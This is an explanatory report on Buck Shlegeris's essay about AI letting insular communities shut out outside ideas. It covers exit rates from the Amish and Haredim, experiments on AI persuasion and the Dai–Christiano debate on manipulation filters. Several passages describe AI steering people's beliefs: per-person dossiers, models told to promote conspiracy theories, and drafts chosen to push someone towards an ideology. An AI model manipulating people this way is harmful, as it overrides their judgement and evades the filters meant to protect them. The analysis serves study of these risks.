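# "Christian homeschoolers in the year 3000": could AI let communities shut out outside ideas for good?

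## What does the post argue?

"Christian homeschoolers in the year 3000" is an essay by Buck Shlegeris about how advanced AI might affect the spread of ideas between communities. Parents and churches have long tried to keep unwelcome ideas away from their members, with limited success, partly because children grow up and leave and old people die. Shlegeris thinks AI could make the outside world more dangerous to people's values and also make it easy to isolate a community almost completely. Some communities might then keep their present beliefs for centuries, or permanently. He uses Christian homeschoolers as his example, but the argument also applies to other communities, religious or not.

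Shlegeris is the chief executive of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation where he has worked since mid-2021. He previously worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety group, and he also mentors for MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. Most of his work is technical, and he called this essay an experiment in writing more breezily than usual and on a broader subject. He wrote it for the *AI Blogging Fellowship*, which the magazine *Asterisk* ran from August 24 to October 6, 2025. Each fellow was to write three posts, and the suggested topics included what good futures with advanced AI might look like. The essay appeared on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites with many readers who worry about AI. He says he is confident that the possibility he describes is worth exploring and that LessWrong's readers are much too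 optimistic about problems of this kind, but he is not confident that events will go that way, and he gives no probabilities.

### Value lock-in and reflective equilibrium

Value lock-in is a state in which a set of values becomes fixed permanently or for a very long time. People who write about the far future usually apply the term to the whole world. The EA Forum's one-sentence wiki entry, *Value lock-in*, uses it only for the values that determine the long-term future of all life originating on Earth. A homeschool co-op that influences only its own members would not meet that definition.

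In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill uses a looser definition of lock-in. He borrows it from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, who say a feature of the future is locked in once real uncertainty about how it will turn out has shrunk to a much smaller set of possibilities. For values on a global scale, they add that all the powerful actors must hold values from that smaller set and be very unlikely to adopt any others. MacAskill thinks the term should also cover states that people are able to leave, because some of the central cases involve people who could change their minds but won't. Shlegeris never uses the phrase "value lock-in", but an enclave (a community that deliberately limits its members' contact with outside people and ideas) would be a small-scale example of what MacAskill describes if its members could leave at any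 time but didn't for a thousand years.

Reflective equilibrium comes from the political philosopher John Rawls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the method as adjusting one's principles and one's judgements about cases to each other, in the light of relevant argument and theory, until they agree. Someone who believes that lying is always wrong, and also that one should lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding, has to give up one of those beliefs. In a "narrow" equilibrium, the person only makes their existing opinions consistent. The "wide" kind, which Rawls favoured, is impossible to complete in its pure form, because the person would have to consider every principle they might plausibly adopt and all the arguments for it.

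In the debate around Shlegeris's essay, "reflective equilibrium" is used more loosely, to mean the beliefs and values a person would hold after long, well-informed and careful thought. These include beliefs about geology as well as justice. In this sense, the term refers to the result of reflection, whereas Rawls described a procedure. Many people who use it this way expect most of humanity to reach roughly the same result. Rawls's method doesn't guarantee that. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, an argument changes the result only if it persuades the person reflecting, so a believer might hear every argument and remain a believer. But if an enclave's AI keeps rival arguments out, its members can reach at most a narrow reflective equilibrium.

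### Four disasters that do not happen

Shlegeris reaches his scenario by what he calls swerving around obstacles. Each time he comes to a way AI could ruin the future, he names it, assumes it won't happen, and looks at what remains.

1. AI systems do not take over. They stay aligned, at least in the rough sense that they do what people want and do not seize power for themselves.
2. No person or small group takes over either. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, does not end up owning the reachable universe, and no US president becomes emperor of the Earth. Power stays spread among people in something vaguely like today's pattern.
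3. The loss of jobs does not leave people destitute. Taxes on AI companies pay for something like a universal basic income, and most people can afford AI assistants and whatever else they need.
4. No central decision settles how far AIs may help people preserve beliefs that wider contact or further thought would change. Governments neither force every AI to show its users diverse perspectives nor allow complete freedom to build sealed bubbles. Society muddles through on something like current norms, which already vary: the United States is much friendlier to homeschooling than many other rich countries.

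Shlegeris's claim is conditional. He argues that even if all four dangers pass, things won't necessarily work out on their own. He does not predict that the dangers will all pass, and he says he hopes to face a problem like this one rather than a simpler and worse fate.

The essay later relies on the assumption of a basic income, because that makes isolation affordable. The assumption about central decisions is the least precise of the four and probably the most important to the argument. Read literally, it rules out unlimited freedom to build closed bubbles, but Shlegeris goes on to describe a world with completely sealed ones. In reply to readers, he gave a version that fits the rest of the essay better, in which no central authority enforces a policy and people use AIs as they wish, much as they may now isolate themselves and their families. Several of those readers doubted that companies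 or governments would leave people this free.

### From scarier media to ageless elders

The post begins with changes in the wider world. Shlegeris thinks the time he spent online without supervision as a teenager was good for him. He would be scared to see teenagers do the same now, because companies have tuned the internet to hold attention and, as he reads the evidence, smartphones have damaged adolescent mental health. He expects AI to make feeds superhumanly good at capturing attention. Culture would also change faster, because AIs that produce media can test provocative new positions far more quickly than human writers can and keep the ones that catch on.

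He also expects culture to splinter. Talented writers and producers are scarce, so a small community's books and films tend to be worse than the mainstream's, and its members drift to the mainstream even when the community's own ideas would have suited them more. Cheap AI talent removes that disadvantage. His argument relies on abundant AI talent both making the outside more hazardous and giving an enclave the means to hold its members' attention.

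The post also warns about manipulation. A con artist will study a target for months only if the likely takings exceed the cost of the work, which is why the very rich attract this treatment and most people do not. Once AI labour is cheap enough relative to an ordinary person's savings, targeting everybody becomes profitable. Shlegeris imagines AIs compiling a dossier on each person, and a stranger flirting according to a plan that an AI spent the equivalent of years preparing. He concedes that parents who want to shield their children from this will be right about the danger, so people who wall themselves off need not be foolish or bigoted. They may be reacting sensibly to a real threat, while also locking in much that has nothing to do with it.

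Shlegeris argues that AI will also make it easier to keep children away from mainstream culture. Doing so now takes constant work. Parents have to vet books, films, websites and friends, find an alternative curriculum for each subject, and live near enough like-minded families to form a community. Churches help with youth groups, summer camps, Christian rock and Christian romance novels, but outside ideas still get in. Shlegeris imagines an AI that writes ten thousand novels that share the family's values and are as gripping as secular bestsellers. It teaches calculus to the standard of a leading university and never mentions evolution. It also reads every message a child sends or receives, and intervenes at the right moment.

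Shlegeris argues, though, that the biggest drawback of enclave life today is lost opportunity. Children from insular communities often lack the credentials, contacts and cultural knowledge that lead to good jobs, so parents have to weigh the spiritual danger of the outside world against their children's material prospects. That trade-off disappears if nobody needs a job and an AI can handle any remaining dealings with outsiders.

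Death is the last of the old pressures. Culture often changes because one generation replaces another, and Shlegeris asks what happens if medicine abolishes ageing and the church elders who set the rules in 2025 still run the same institutions in 3025. MacAskill also thinks death helps keep values from becoming entrenched, and cites the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances as older scientists die. MacAskill adds that parents might one day be able to choose their children's preferences. Shlegeris does not rely on this, but it matters to his argument because a community could use it to stay the same even if its elders still died. MacAskill also suggests that believers, including long-lived ones, might alter their own minds so that no evidence could shake their faith. This worries him for the long term where the people who do it will hold power for an extremely long time.

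Whether people would do this, and not just whether they could, depends on a claim about psychology. Shlegeris distinguishes object-level beliefs, which are beliefs about the world or about right and wrong, such as "the Earth is young", from meta-level principles, which are rules about how to form beliefs, such as "believe what you would believe if better informed". He thinks that when a principle conflicts with a belief central to their identity, most people will drop the principle. If a superintelligent AI tells a devout Christian that the faith is unfounded, he expects the Christian to stop using that AI, perhaps switching to an equally capable competitor that gives a more agreeable answer. He expects parents who hear that diverse viewpoints would help their children reach reflective equilibrium to dispute that measure of success and change nothing. He suspects his friends disagree because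 they assume that everyone thinks as they do.

### The pastor's question

Shlegeris gives one detailed example, which he calls extreme. Within a year of the best AI systems becoming able to automate AI research, a pastor asks an AI how more contact with AI will affect his congregation. The AI answers that the congregation will grow more faithful over time if it deliberately uses AI to defend its faith, and that otherwise its members will lose their religion. The pastor asks for advice, and the AI tells him in detail which content filters to install, how to teach a youth curriculum that inoculates against doubt, and what monitoring systems to use. Part of the congregation follows the plan and keeps its faith through the Singularity, the period of runaway change that AI-driven research sets off, and for a long time afterwards.

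In the story, the AI gives the pastor an honest forecast and then does as he asks, which is roughly what people hope for from an aligned system. The pastor never asks whether his religion is true, and the AI does not bring it up. Congregations have mostly lost members gradually, through many small exposures to outside ideas, none of which looked like a decision to stop believing. The forecast shows the pastor where this drift leads and so makes it a choice between two outcomes. He is unlikely to pick the one in which his church empties.

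This also eases an apparent conflict in the essay, which treats people as easy to change when it discusses media and manipulation but as stubborn when it discusses psychology. Both can be true if people resist only the changes they see coming. Shlegeris says something close to this when he writes that people are especially likely to reject open-ended reflection if they can easily see that it would change them in ways they find horrifying. An AI that forecasts well makes such changes easy to see.

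The early date also matters. MacAskill describes how a government that can secure its power for ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, and then use those twenty to secure the next forty. A congregation could do the same, so its first filters would only have to last until better ones arrived, not for a thousand years. The story doesn't discuss the children, who get the curriculum and the monitoring without having asked the question.

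### Which steps carry the conclusion

The steps are claims of different kinds, and the conclusion would survive the loss of some of them.

| Step | Kind of claim | If it turns out false |
|---|---|---|
| Outside culture becomes more dangerous | Forecast about technology, plus a value judgement about which changes count as harm | Committed groups keep their old motives, but fewer new people want walls |
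| AI makes isolation nearly complete | Forecast about technology | Outside ideas keep leaking in, as they do now |
| Isolation no longer costs a livelihood | Forecast about technology and politics | Enclaves stay small, because few people will pay the price |
| The old guard never dies | Forecast about technology | Each generation has to win over the next, or engineer its beliefs |
| Most people protect their core beliefs | Claim about psychology | Many enclaves open from within, though a stubborn minority might not |

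The modest conclusion, that some enclaves last for a very long time, depends on near-complete isolation and some way around generational turnover. It also requires the psychological claim to be true of a minority. Shlegeris asserts it of most people, which is far more than a single co-op requires. Danger outside and low costs inside mainly affect how many people end up living in enclaves. These predictions don't require a value judgement, but Shlegeris also argues that the outcome would be bad, on two separate grounds.

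One of them concerns power. He finds it plausible that after the Singularity only people who were alive at the time will have the vote, because otherwise control would pass to whichever group produced the most descendants. If people also stopped ageing, the electorate would never change. If a tenth of the original voters belonged to enclaves and stayed in them, a tenth of the vote would always be cast by people whose information about the rest of society was filtered. Such a minority bloc would not amount to global value lock-in on the definition MacAskill borrows, since other powerful actors could still change their minds. This worry rests on more assumptions than anything else in the essay, namely that no new voters are added, that existing voters do not die, and that enclaves have enough members to matter.

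The other ground doesn't depend on any of that. Shlegeris writes that the enclaves' survival would be "a bummer" even if they were an irrelevant minority. He used to think humanity had a chance at an enlightened utopia, in which people were basically reasonable, if it survived the arrival of AI as capable as people. He now thinks that pretty unlikely. The essay ends with the co-op of its title still meeting every Wednesday and teaching that the Earth is less than ten thousand years old. Its members need not be suffering or under threat, and may well be content. To share his regret, a reader has to think that something is lost anyway. Shlegeris mostly doesn't say whether the loss is in the false belief, in the children never hearing the alternative, or in the hope he has given up.

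## Could AI make isolation last for centuries?

No community has lived behind AI filters long enough for us to learn much from it. The closest evidence comes from groups that have kept apart from modern society without AI, especially from the share of their children who stay in the group.

### How many people leave

The Amish are a Christian group in North America who travel by horse and buggy, speak a German dialect and end schooling after the eighth grade. About 85% of people born Amish remain Amish, the demographer Cory Anderson said in an interview with Penn State. His recent study used 71 church directories from 2009 to 2020, which cover about nine in ten Amish, according to the website Amish America. Stricter groups keep more of their children. In Ohio in 2005, the very conservative Andy Weaver Amish kept 97%, the Old Order 86% and the more relaxed New Order 60%, according to figures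 from Charles Hurst and David McConnell cited in *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish* (Hickey, 2011).

One Ohio Amish settlement kept a larger share of its children as it became less isolated, which doesn't fit the obvious explanation that strict groups keep members by letting in fewer outside ideas. Greksa and Korbin (2002), in *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish*, traced the adult children in the Geauga settlement's 1993 directory. About 30% of those born between 1928 and 1937 had left the Amish, against about 5% of those born between 1958 and 1967. Over the same decades, men moved from farms into factories and building crews, and young people met more outsiders. Greksa and Korbin suggest that the two ways of life had grown so far apart that Amish identity became clearer, and that young people who had seen both mostly preferred their own. Hickey adds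 that the outside world had come to look more threatening to anyone with Amish values. This supports Shlegeris's first step, since an alarming outside world seems able to hold a community together even when it isn't very isolated.

Among Haredi (ultra-Orthodox) Jews in Israel, the share who leave varies widely by faction. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Transitions Between Religious Groups among Israeli Jews* estimates that by 2017, 13.3% of people aged 20 to 64 who grew up Haredi had left. The rate was 5.4% among Hasidim, 8.6% among "Lithuanians" and 26.4% among Sephardim, many of whom had parents who became Haredi as adults.

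The rate of leaving also fell and then rose again. Tercatin's *Study finds growing numbers leaving Haredi community, but many staying religious* reports a 2025 analysis by Out for Change, an organisation that helps people who leave. The analysis used government surveys that ask adults how religious they are now and how religious their household was when they were 15. About 13% of those born between 1957 and 1961 had left. The community closed itself off in the 1970s, and the rate fell to around 7.5% for the next cohorts. It has since climbed to 12.5% for people born between 1997 and 2001. These rates are lower than the institute's, but both analyses find that leaving is rising among the young. Closing the community off therefore seems to have worked for about a generation before becoming less effective.

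For religiously homeschooled children, Shlegeris's own example, the evidence is much thinner. *Diverse Outcomes for a Diverse Population* (Cheng and Watson, 2025) used a 2023 survey of 2,350 Americans aged 24 to 39, of whom 181 had been homeschooled for at least a year. Religious belief and practice increased with years of homeschooling. Cheng and Watson adjusted for a religious upbringing, but they warn that their data can't establish cause, and only 17% of the 181 were homeschooled throughout. A long-term study of 12,000 nurses' children, described in Christianity Today, also found more churchgoing among young adults who had been homeschooled, but it didn't measure whether they kept their parents' faith. The Gen2 Survey of nearly 10,000 churched millennials did cover this, and found that the homeschooled were less likely to leave their parents' faith, according to Christian News Network,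 though a home-education research institute co-published the survey. None of these studies provides a retention rate to compare with the Amish one. Among all US adults, 35% no longer identify with their childhood religion, according to Pew data reported in Christian Today's *New study uncovers why some people leave their childhood faith*.

### Why they leave, and what a basic income would change

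Arguments against the faith play a smaller part in decisions to leave than one might expect. Adar Anisman, who led the Out for Change research, told Tercatin that leaving is more a sociological phenomenon than a religious one, and two-thirds of former Haredim still call themselves religious or traditional-religious. Hurst and McConnell, quoted in Amish America's *The ex-Amish community*, say people leave the Amish mainly because they want fewer restrictions or "a more intense religious experience". In *Why do Amish people leave their communities?*, the sociologist Caroline Faulkner reports preliminary results from her interviews with former members, which suggest that close friendships with non-Amish co-workers mattered more than dealings with customers because friends offered new ways of thinking and practical help with life outside.

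A filter that removes evolution from biology lessons would do nothing about most of this. In Shlegeris's scenario, nobody has co-workers, because nobody needs a job. An AI that supplies good novels, games and company might also make a restricted life feel less restricted. But the wish for a looser life or a more fervent church doesn't come from a hostile idea that a monitor could have caught.

Shielding may also backfire. A reader's letter in The American Conservative's *Children Of The Bubble* describes homeschooled friends whose faith collapsed when they encountered mainstream science at college. The letter writer thinks those who had studied older Christian traditions were more likely to keep their faith. This is only an anecdote, but if it's right, shielding children endangers their faith unless the shielding never fails. The pastor's AI in Shlegeris's story seems to allow for this, since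 its youth curriculum inoculates against doubt.

Money can help people stay in a community or leave it. The Israel Democracy Institute found the lowest leaving rates among Haredim born in the 1970s, who were in their twenties during an economically and politically good period for the community, before sharp subsidy cuts in 2003. This fits Shlegeris's claim that enclaves hold better when staying costs less. But leaving is also financially hard at present. Tercatin reports that 58% of former Haredi men work in low-skilled jobs, against 33% of current Haredi men, and Hickey thinks eight years of schooling makes it hard for the Amish to join the outside world. A basic income paid to each person would make leaving easier too, and an AI tutor could fill the gaps in a leaver's education within months. Shlegeris considers only the effect on staying. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether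 the money goes to individuals or to households and churches, and on whether a young person may use an AI that the elders don't control.

A community can also keep most of its members while its beliefs change. Hickey writes that Quaker communities in the nineteenth century kept some of their members by relaxing their rules, and lost their distinct culture in the process. Even the Geauga Amish came to accept factory work, which had once been grounds for excommunication, according to Greksa and Korbin. An enclave that lasts until the year 3000 could be teaching something its founders would reject.

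### Hanson's route: more children

The economist Robin Hanson describes a similar future that doesn't depend on AI. In essays on his blog *Overcoming Bias*, he argues that birth rates in the world's dominant culture have fallen below replacement and may stay there. Insular groups with many children, such as the Amish and the Haredim, keep growing and could replace the mainstream within a few centuries. Their insularity protects them from the norms that lower everyone else's birth rate.

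Amish church districts grew from 200 in 1951 to 3,115 in 2025, doubling about every 19 years, according to Elizabethtown College's *Population Growth*. The Haredi population grows by about 4.2% a year, doubling about every 17 years, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox Society* (2025). If today's roughly 411,000 Amish kept doubling about every 19 years, they would outnumber today's US population in about 180 years.

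This route can work even if many people leave. Anderson finds that Amish women have 6.1 children on average, so the group would keep growing even if only about a third of the children stayed. Converts add almost nothing to this growth, since Anderson and Stephanie Thiehoff could find only 154 in nearly a century. Hanson's argument requires fertility to stay high for many generations, which is uncertain. Ynet's *One in eight Israelis is Haredi; decline in birth rates continues* reports that Haredi fertility recently fell to 6.1, its lowest in 43 years.

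Hanson's enclaves depend on new generations, whereas Shlegeris's are most secure if the old generation never dies. A community could combine the two, since AI would lower the cost of raising eight children, and filters on outside ideas would help keep those children in the community.

### If the elders never die

An end to ageing would slow cultural change more if culture changes mainly because new people replace old ones, rather than because people change their minds. Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared these two explanations using 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same Americans three times over four years. If someone gives a new answer in the second interview because they have changed their mind, their third answer should resemble the second. If they have a settled view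 and the second answer was only a temporary variation, the third should be as close to the first as to the second. The results mostly fitted the pattern expected from settled views. Lasting change did happen, somewhat more often among younger people and on questions about public behaviour and high-profile issues.

Religion in America seems to follow the generational pattern. David Voas and Mark Chaves (2016), in *Is the United States a Counterexample to the Secularization Thesis?*, attribute its decline to each cohort being less religious than the one before. By contrast, Dawn Baunach (2011), in *Decomposing Trends in Attitudes Toward Gay Marriage, 1988–2006*, attributes about two-thirds of the shift in attitudes to same-sex marriage to individuals changing their views and a third to younger generations replacing older ones. So adults can change their views considerably on a moral question,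 but the whole country was arguing about this one, and an enclave would presumably filter that argument out.

Shlegeris's fourth step therefore has decent support, at least for religious belief over ordinary lifetimes, but it is much less certain over a thousand years. A millennium contains 250 four-year periods, and a drift too small for Kiley and Vaisey to detect in one of them could add up to a different religion. No one knows whether older people change their beliefs less because of their brains or their circumstances. If the brain is the reason, a 900-year-old with the brain of a 25-year-old might stay as open to change as the young people in the survey.

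### A leaving rate compounded over 1,000 years

If a community had no births, deaths or returns, and a fixed share *r* of its remaining members left each year, the share left after 1,000 years would be (1 − *r*)^1000.

| Share leaving each year | Time until half have left | Share left after 1,000 years | Left from a congregation of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 0.004% | Almost certainly nobody |
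| 0.1% | 693 years | 37% | About 184 |
| 0.01% | 6,931 years | 90% | About 452 |

A community could lose 1% of its members a year and still look healthy for decades, but to last a millennium it would have to cut that to about 0.1%. The Israel Democracy Institute estimates that about 3,000 people leave Haredi communities each year, or about a quarter of 1% of the 1.26 million Haredim in Israel at the end of 2024. At that rate, about 9% would remain after 1,000 years. But most people who leave do so by 25, so a population of ageless adults would probably lose members more slowly.

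The least realistic assumption in the calculation is that the leaving rate stays fixed. Suppose that nine-tenths of the members leave at 1% a year and the committed tenth at 0.01%. The people most likely to leave would go first, so the average rate would fall over time, and the enclave would shrink to about 9% of its original members, nearly all of them from the committed tenth. If the average rate instead stayed at its starting level of about 0.9%, only about one member in 8,000 would be left at the end. In Greksa and Korbin's data, 22 of the 674 families accounted for 37% of all the children who left, which suggests that people do differ in how likely they are to leave.

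The same data are also consistent with less stable retention. The second child left the Amish in 24.5% of families where the first-born had left, compared with 6.1% of other families. Greksa and Korbin suggest that some families may have passed on Amish values badly, or that younger siblings may follow after seeing the elder manage outside. If the second explanation is right, each departure makes the remaining members more likely to leave. Members may also leave all at once, after a scandal or a split. A community with a 10% chance of breaking up in each century has only a 35% chance of lasting ten centuries, even if its members are loyal in between.

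Births also affect how long isolation can last, because each child has to decide, usually between about 17 and 25, whether to stay. If 85% of each generation stays and generations last 25 years, the chance that an unbroken line of descendants stays for 1,000 years is about 0.15%. At 97%, it is about 30%. The community can still grow, as the Amish do, because large families more than replace those who leave. A community whose members don't age and who have few children avoids most of this risk, but the homeschoolers in Shlegeris's title have children to teach, so they face it.

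### Can AI shift strong beliefs?

Shlegeris's first step also requires AI to be good at changing people's minds. An older essay, *Risks from AI persuasion*, which draws heavily on Carl Shulman's ideas, argued that evolution should have made people hard to sway in brief encounters with strangers. It predicted that long relationships with AI companions and assistants would sway people more, and compared their possible effect to that of a charismatic and opinionated spouse. It also predicted "isolated ideological clades", as people shield themselves and their children from rival AIs. Experiments have since tested how persuasive AI is in brief encounters.

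In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The most persuasive set-up moved people about 16 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, and 26 points if they had started opposed. A month after a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

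Tailoring the message to the person added less than a point, which fits poorly with Shlegeris's picture of AIs that study a dossier on each target. But Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, found a benefit from tailoring in debates with 900 participants. When GPT-4 had basic personal details about its opponent, the odds that the opponent came to agree with it more were 81% higher than with a human debater. Neither experiment gave an AI anything like years of private messages.

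Loyalty to a candidate is harder to shift. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had Americans talk to an AI that supported one of the 2024 presidential candidates. Likely Trump voters moved about 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and likely Harris voters moved about 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the AI's candidate moved by about 10 points.

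The best evidence on beliefs that matter to people's identity comes from studies of conspiracy theories. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 believers argue with GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average and hadn't recovered two months later. It fell even among people who considered the theory important to who they were, though most participants still believed to some degree. In a 2026 follow-up, *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies*, Costello and colleagues recruited people who were unsure about a theory. When told to argue for the theory, GPT-4o raised belief about as effectively as it lowered belief when told to argue against it. It was much worse at promoting the theories when told to use only accurate information.

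So AI can shift strong beliefs in whichever direction it argues, though the true side seems to have an advantage if the AI has to stick to the truth. The models tested are well behind those of late 2026, so newer models would probably have at least as large an effect. None of the experiments tried to talk anyone out of a religion, and all the participants had agreed to a conversation, which a devout person could decline.

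The partial fading of persuasion matters most for enclaves. If more than half of an effect can disappear in a month, a persuader needs to come back, and the AI that talks to a child there every day is the one the parents chose. On this evidence, persuasive AI helps whoever controls access more than it helps an outsider who reaches the child once.

### Filters that can't recognise an honest argument

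People who want protection from manipulation without isolating themselves would need a filter that lets good arguments through. In 2021, Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about philosophy and AI, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued about whether such a filter is possible. They were commenting on a story Christiano had written about how alignment might fail.

Dai asked how people in such a world would avoid hostile content without retreating into a bubble of trusted AIs and humans. Christiano expected a mixture of defences. People would ignore most strangers, senders would face legal liability or forfeit a deposit if a message did harm, and automated systems would read messages first and report their intended effect. He mainly argued that an attacker who picks a message because it will lead him into an error must be able to predict that effect, so a defender with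 equally good AI can predict it too and block the message or attach a warning. He thought the problem, like cybersecurity, was not especially hard in principle but might be too hard for civilisation to cope with in practice.

Dai replied by describing a subtler attack. Someone tells an AI to steer Christiano towards a chosen ideology through what looks like an ordinary conversation about ethics, perhaps over years. If the AI's argument contains a mistake, it is a philosophical one, and neither Christiano nor his own AI can spot it, because nobody has worked out which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to philosophical truth.

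Christiano answered with a simple model in which his AI estimates X, the judgement he would reach after ideal deliberation, from X′, the judgement he actually reaches. If an attacker's message shifts X′, and the AI has all the information the attacker has, it can predict the shift and correct for it, so the attacker can't predictably bias the estimate. He conceded that nobody has a definition of ideal deliberation, and that the attacker may know things about other people that the defender doesn't.

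Christiano then worked through a version of Dai's attack in which the AI drafts several replies that a human might plausibly give and sends the one that pushes hardest towards the ideology. Suppose honest replies push as often one way as the other, with a typical push of one unit. The strongest of five drafts will push by about 1.2 units on average. After four messages the total is about 4.7 units, where honest conversation would typically stay within about 2. Christiano's point was that a careful defender should be getting suspicious by then. But this test works only if honest replies would balance out. If the ideology is correct, honest replies would also lean towards it, and the defender never sees the drafts that the attacker threw away. Christiano accepted that the defender might then be unable to tell a rigged conversation from a good argument. He thought this could happen only where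 the right answer depends on things that other people know and the defender doesn't, or where the AI is meant to defer to a discussion that includes those people.

Dai thought the consequences could be permanent. If filters work by modelling what an uncompromised person would say, anyone who changes their mind in a way the model didn't predict starts to look compromised. Their own AI might warn them that voicing the new view will get them blocked, and they might keep quiet. Moral progress would then depend on what the filters predict. People also couldn't easily work together to improve the filters, because a proposal to change them might itself be an attack. Christiano hoped to put off most moral deliberation until the dangerous period was over. He worried more about whether people would stop arguing in the meantime than about whether they could learn to trust each other again afterwards.

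Shutting out all outside criticism is much easier than protecting people only from manipulation, because an enclave that blocks honest argument too never has to tell the two apart. Existing AI is close to being able to filter out everything critical of the faith. Building a filter that stops manipulation but lets through arguments that ought to change people's minds may require philosophy that nobody has done. If that filter arrives late or never, people who would have preferred it may settle for one that blocks all criticism.

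## Would people choose to reflect, and what is lost if they do not?

Many people Shlegeris knows are more hopeful than he is, because they think anyone who reflected carefully would stop wanting to live cut off from outside ideas. They expect that, given enough time, the homeschoolers would notice that the geology doesn't fit a young Earth, and that nearly everyone would end up close to secular liberalism, or at least open to changing their minds. Shlegeris once felt something similar. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, which he recorded around mid-2025 with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, he recalls reading LessWrong as a child in about 2010 and feeling that the future would be pretty good as long as AI didn't kill everyone.

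### Two hopes about reflection

One source of this optimism is a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Shlegeris later worked. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) suggests that the first superintelligent AI should work out what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, and act where those wishes agree. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky described the task as combining the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species.

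Yudkowsky's proposal doesn't require people to reflect, because the AI does the extrapolating. But it does assume that people wish to be better than they are, since the AI takes its direction partly from that wish. Yudkowsky guessed that the wish was universal across cultures but called his reasoning on this point worthless, and he worried about what would happen if only 20% of people cared about being nice.

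Yudkowsky's proposal also gives people a say in how the AI extrapolates them, by having it count only the desires they would want it to count. If a believer wants his faith held fixed, it isn't clear whether the AI should respect that or correct him because he would want something else if he knew more. Yudkowsky discusses a version of Fred who refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B. He calls this Fred's wishes muddled, because Fred would still be indignant when he found box A empty. Unlike Fred, a homeschooler whose AI keeps out geology never has to discover that he was wrong.

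The long reflection would require more of living people. The philosopher Toby Ord, in his book *The Precipice* (2020), places it after humanity has made itself safe from extinction and before it takes irreversible steps. He accepts that many people might have only a passing interest in it. MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), imagines a world safe from catastrophe in which people can debate what a good life is. He notes the paradox that society might have to lock in some institutions, such as protections for free debate, to stop anyone locking in their values. Although not everyone would have to become a philosopher, both proposals require the people who make the biggest decisions to be willing to act on the debate's conclusions, and everyone else not to have settled the matter beforehand.

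### Why a believer might refuse

People who are sure that their religion is true might welcome reflection because they expect it to prove them right. In one of Yudkowsky's thought experiments, unusually cautious al-Qaeda programmers are building an AI and fear that their own mistakes will ruin the future of Islam. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew building the same AI. They would tell him not to trust his present views and to extrapolate the wishes of all humanity, and they decide to do the same because they expect that everyone who reflects for long enough will come to Islam.

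A believer can agree to open-ended reflection in the hope that it will favour him only while he doesn't know the result. Yudkowsky says he wouldn't want the programmers to discover that everyone ends up an atheist, because they might be tempted to meddle. Shlegeris's pastor has already received a forecast of this kind, so he can no longer agree on that basis.

Shlegeris expects most people in this position to keep the belief and drop the principle. He thinks his friends generalise wrongly from themselves, because they value truth-seeking above most other things and have organised their lives around following arguments.

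MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are similarly doubtful in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They suspect that most people would find the idea of reflecting on what is good confusing, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or see their idealised self as alien and unwelcome. They point out that politicians choose advisers who share their worldview and ask them how to put it into practice, not whether it is wrong. Neither they nor Shlegeris supports these judgements about human nature with data on how people respond to such a choice. The experiments on conspiracy theories are more encouraging, but no one told the participants beforehand how the conversation would change them.

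Nonreligious people can also refuse to follow their reflective selves. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that you are buying your partner a birthday present, but suspect that after ages of ethical thought you would no longer see any reason to give your partner's interests special weight. Most people would still buy the present, and few would call them closed-minded.

### Which idealised self counts?

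An optimist could reply that refusing to reflect is itself a view that the homeschoolers would abandon if they reflected. That may be true, but it settles less than it seems to. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is sympathetic to the idea that what you should value depends on what an idealised version of you would value, but he finds it hard to say which idealised version that should be.

Suppose we idealise each person in the way they presently prefer. Some people would prefer to fix their beliefs early and stop inquiring, so their "idealised" selves would be permanently deceived. Appealing to what they would choose if they were better informed doesn't solve this, because it assumes a different procedure that also needs justifying. Carlsmith compares the problem to defining the best voting system as the one that the best voting system would elect.

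If people approve, after reflection, of how they came to their values, that is only weak evidence that the process was good. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might well describe the process as seeing the light. Adults who grew up in an enclave would probably endorse their upbringing, just as Shlegeris's friends endorse the years they spent arguing on the internet.

Carlsmith finds "full information" the most appealing standard because it seems not to depend on anyone's preferences. But a person who knew everything would be more like a god than a well-read homeschooler. He imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light and can't explain why they are valuable. This being tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether it understands something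 he doesn't or has gone wrong. He also thinks people might reach very different values depending on the order in which they learned things.

Another of his examples is closer to the pastor's situation. A novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors, but it regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to him. Before reading it he may think of this as brainwashing, and afterwards as insight. If he decides not to read it, he is doing much the same as a pastor who installs a filter.

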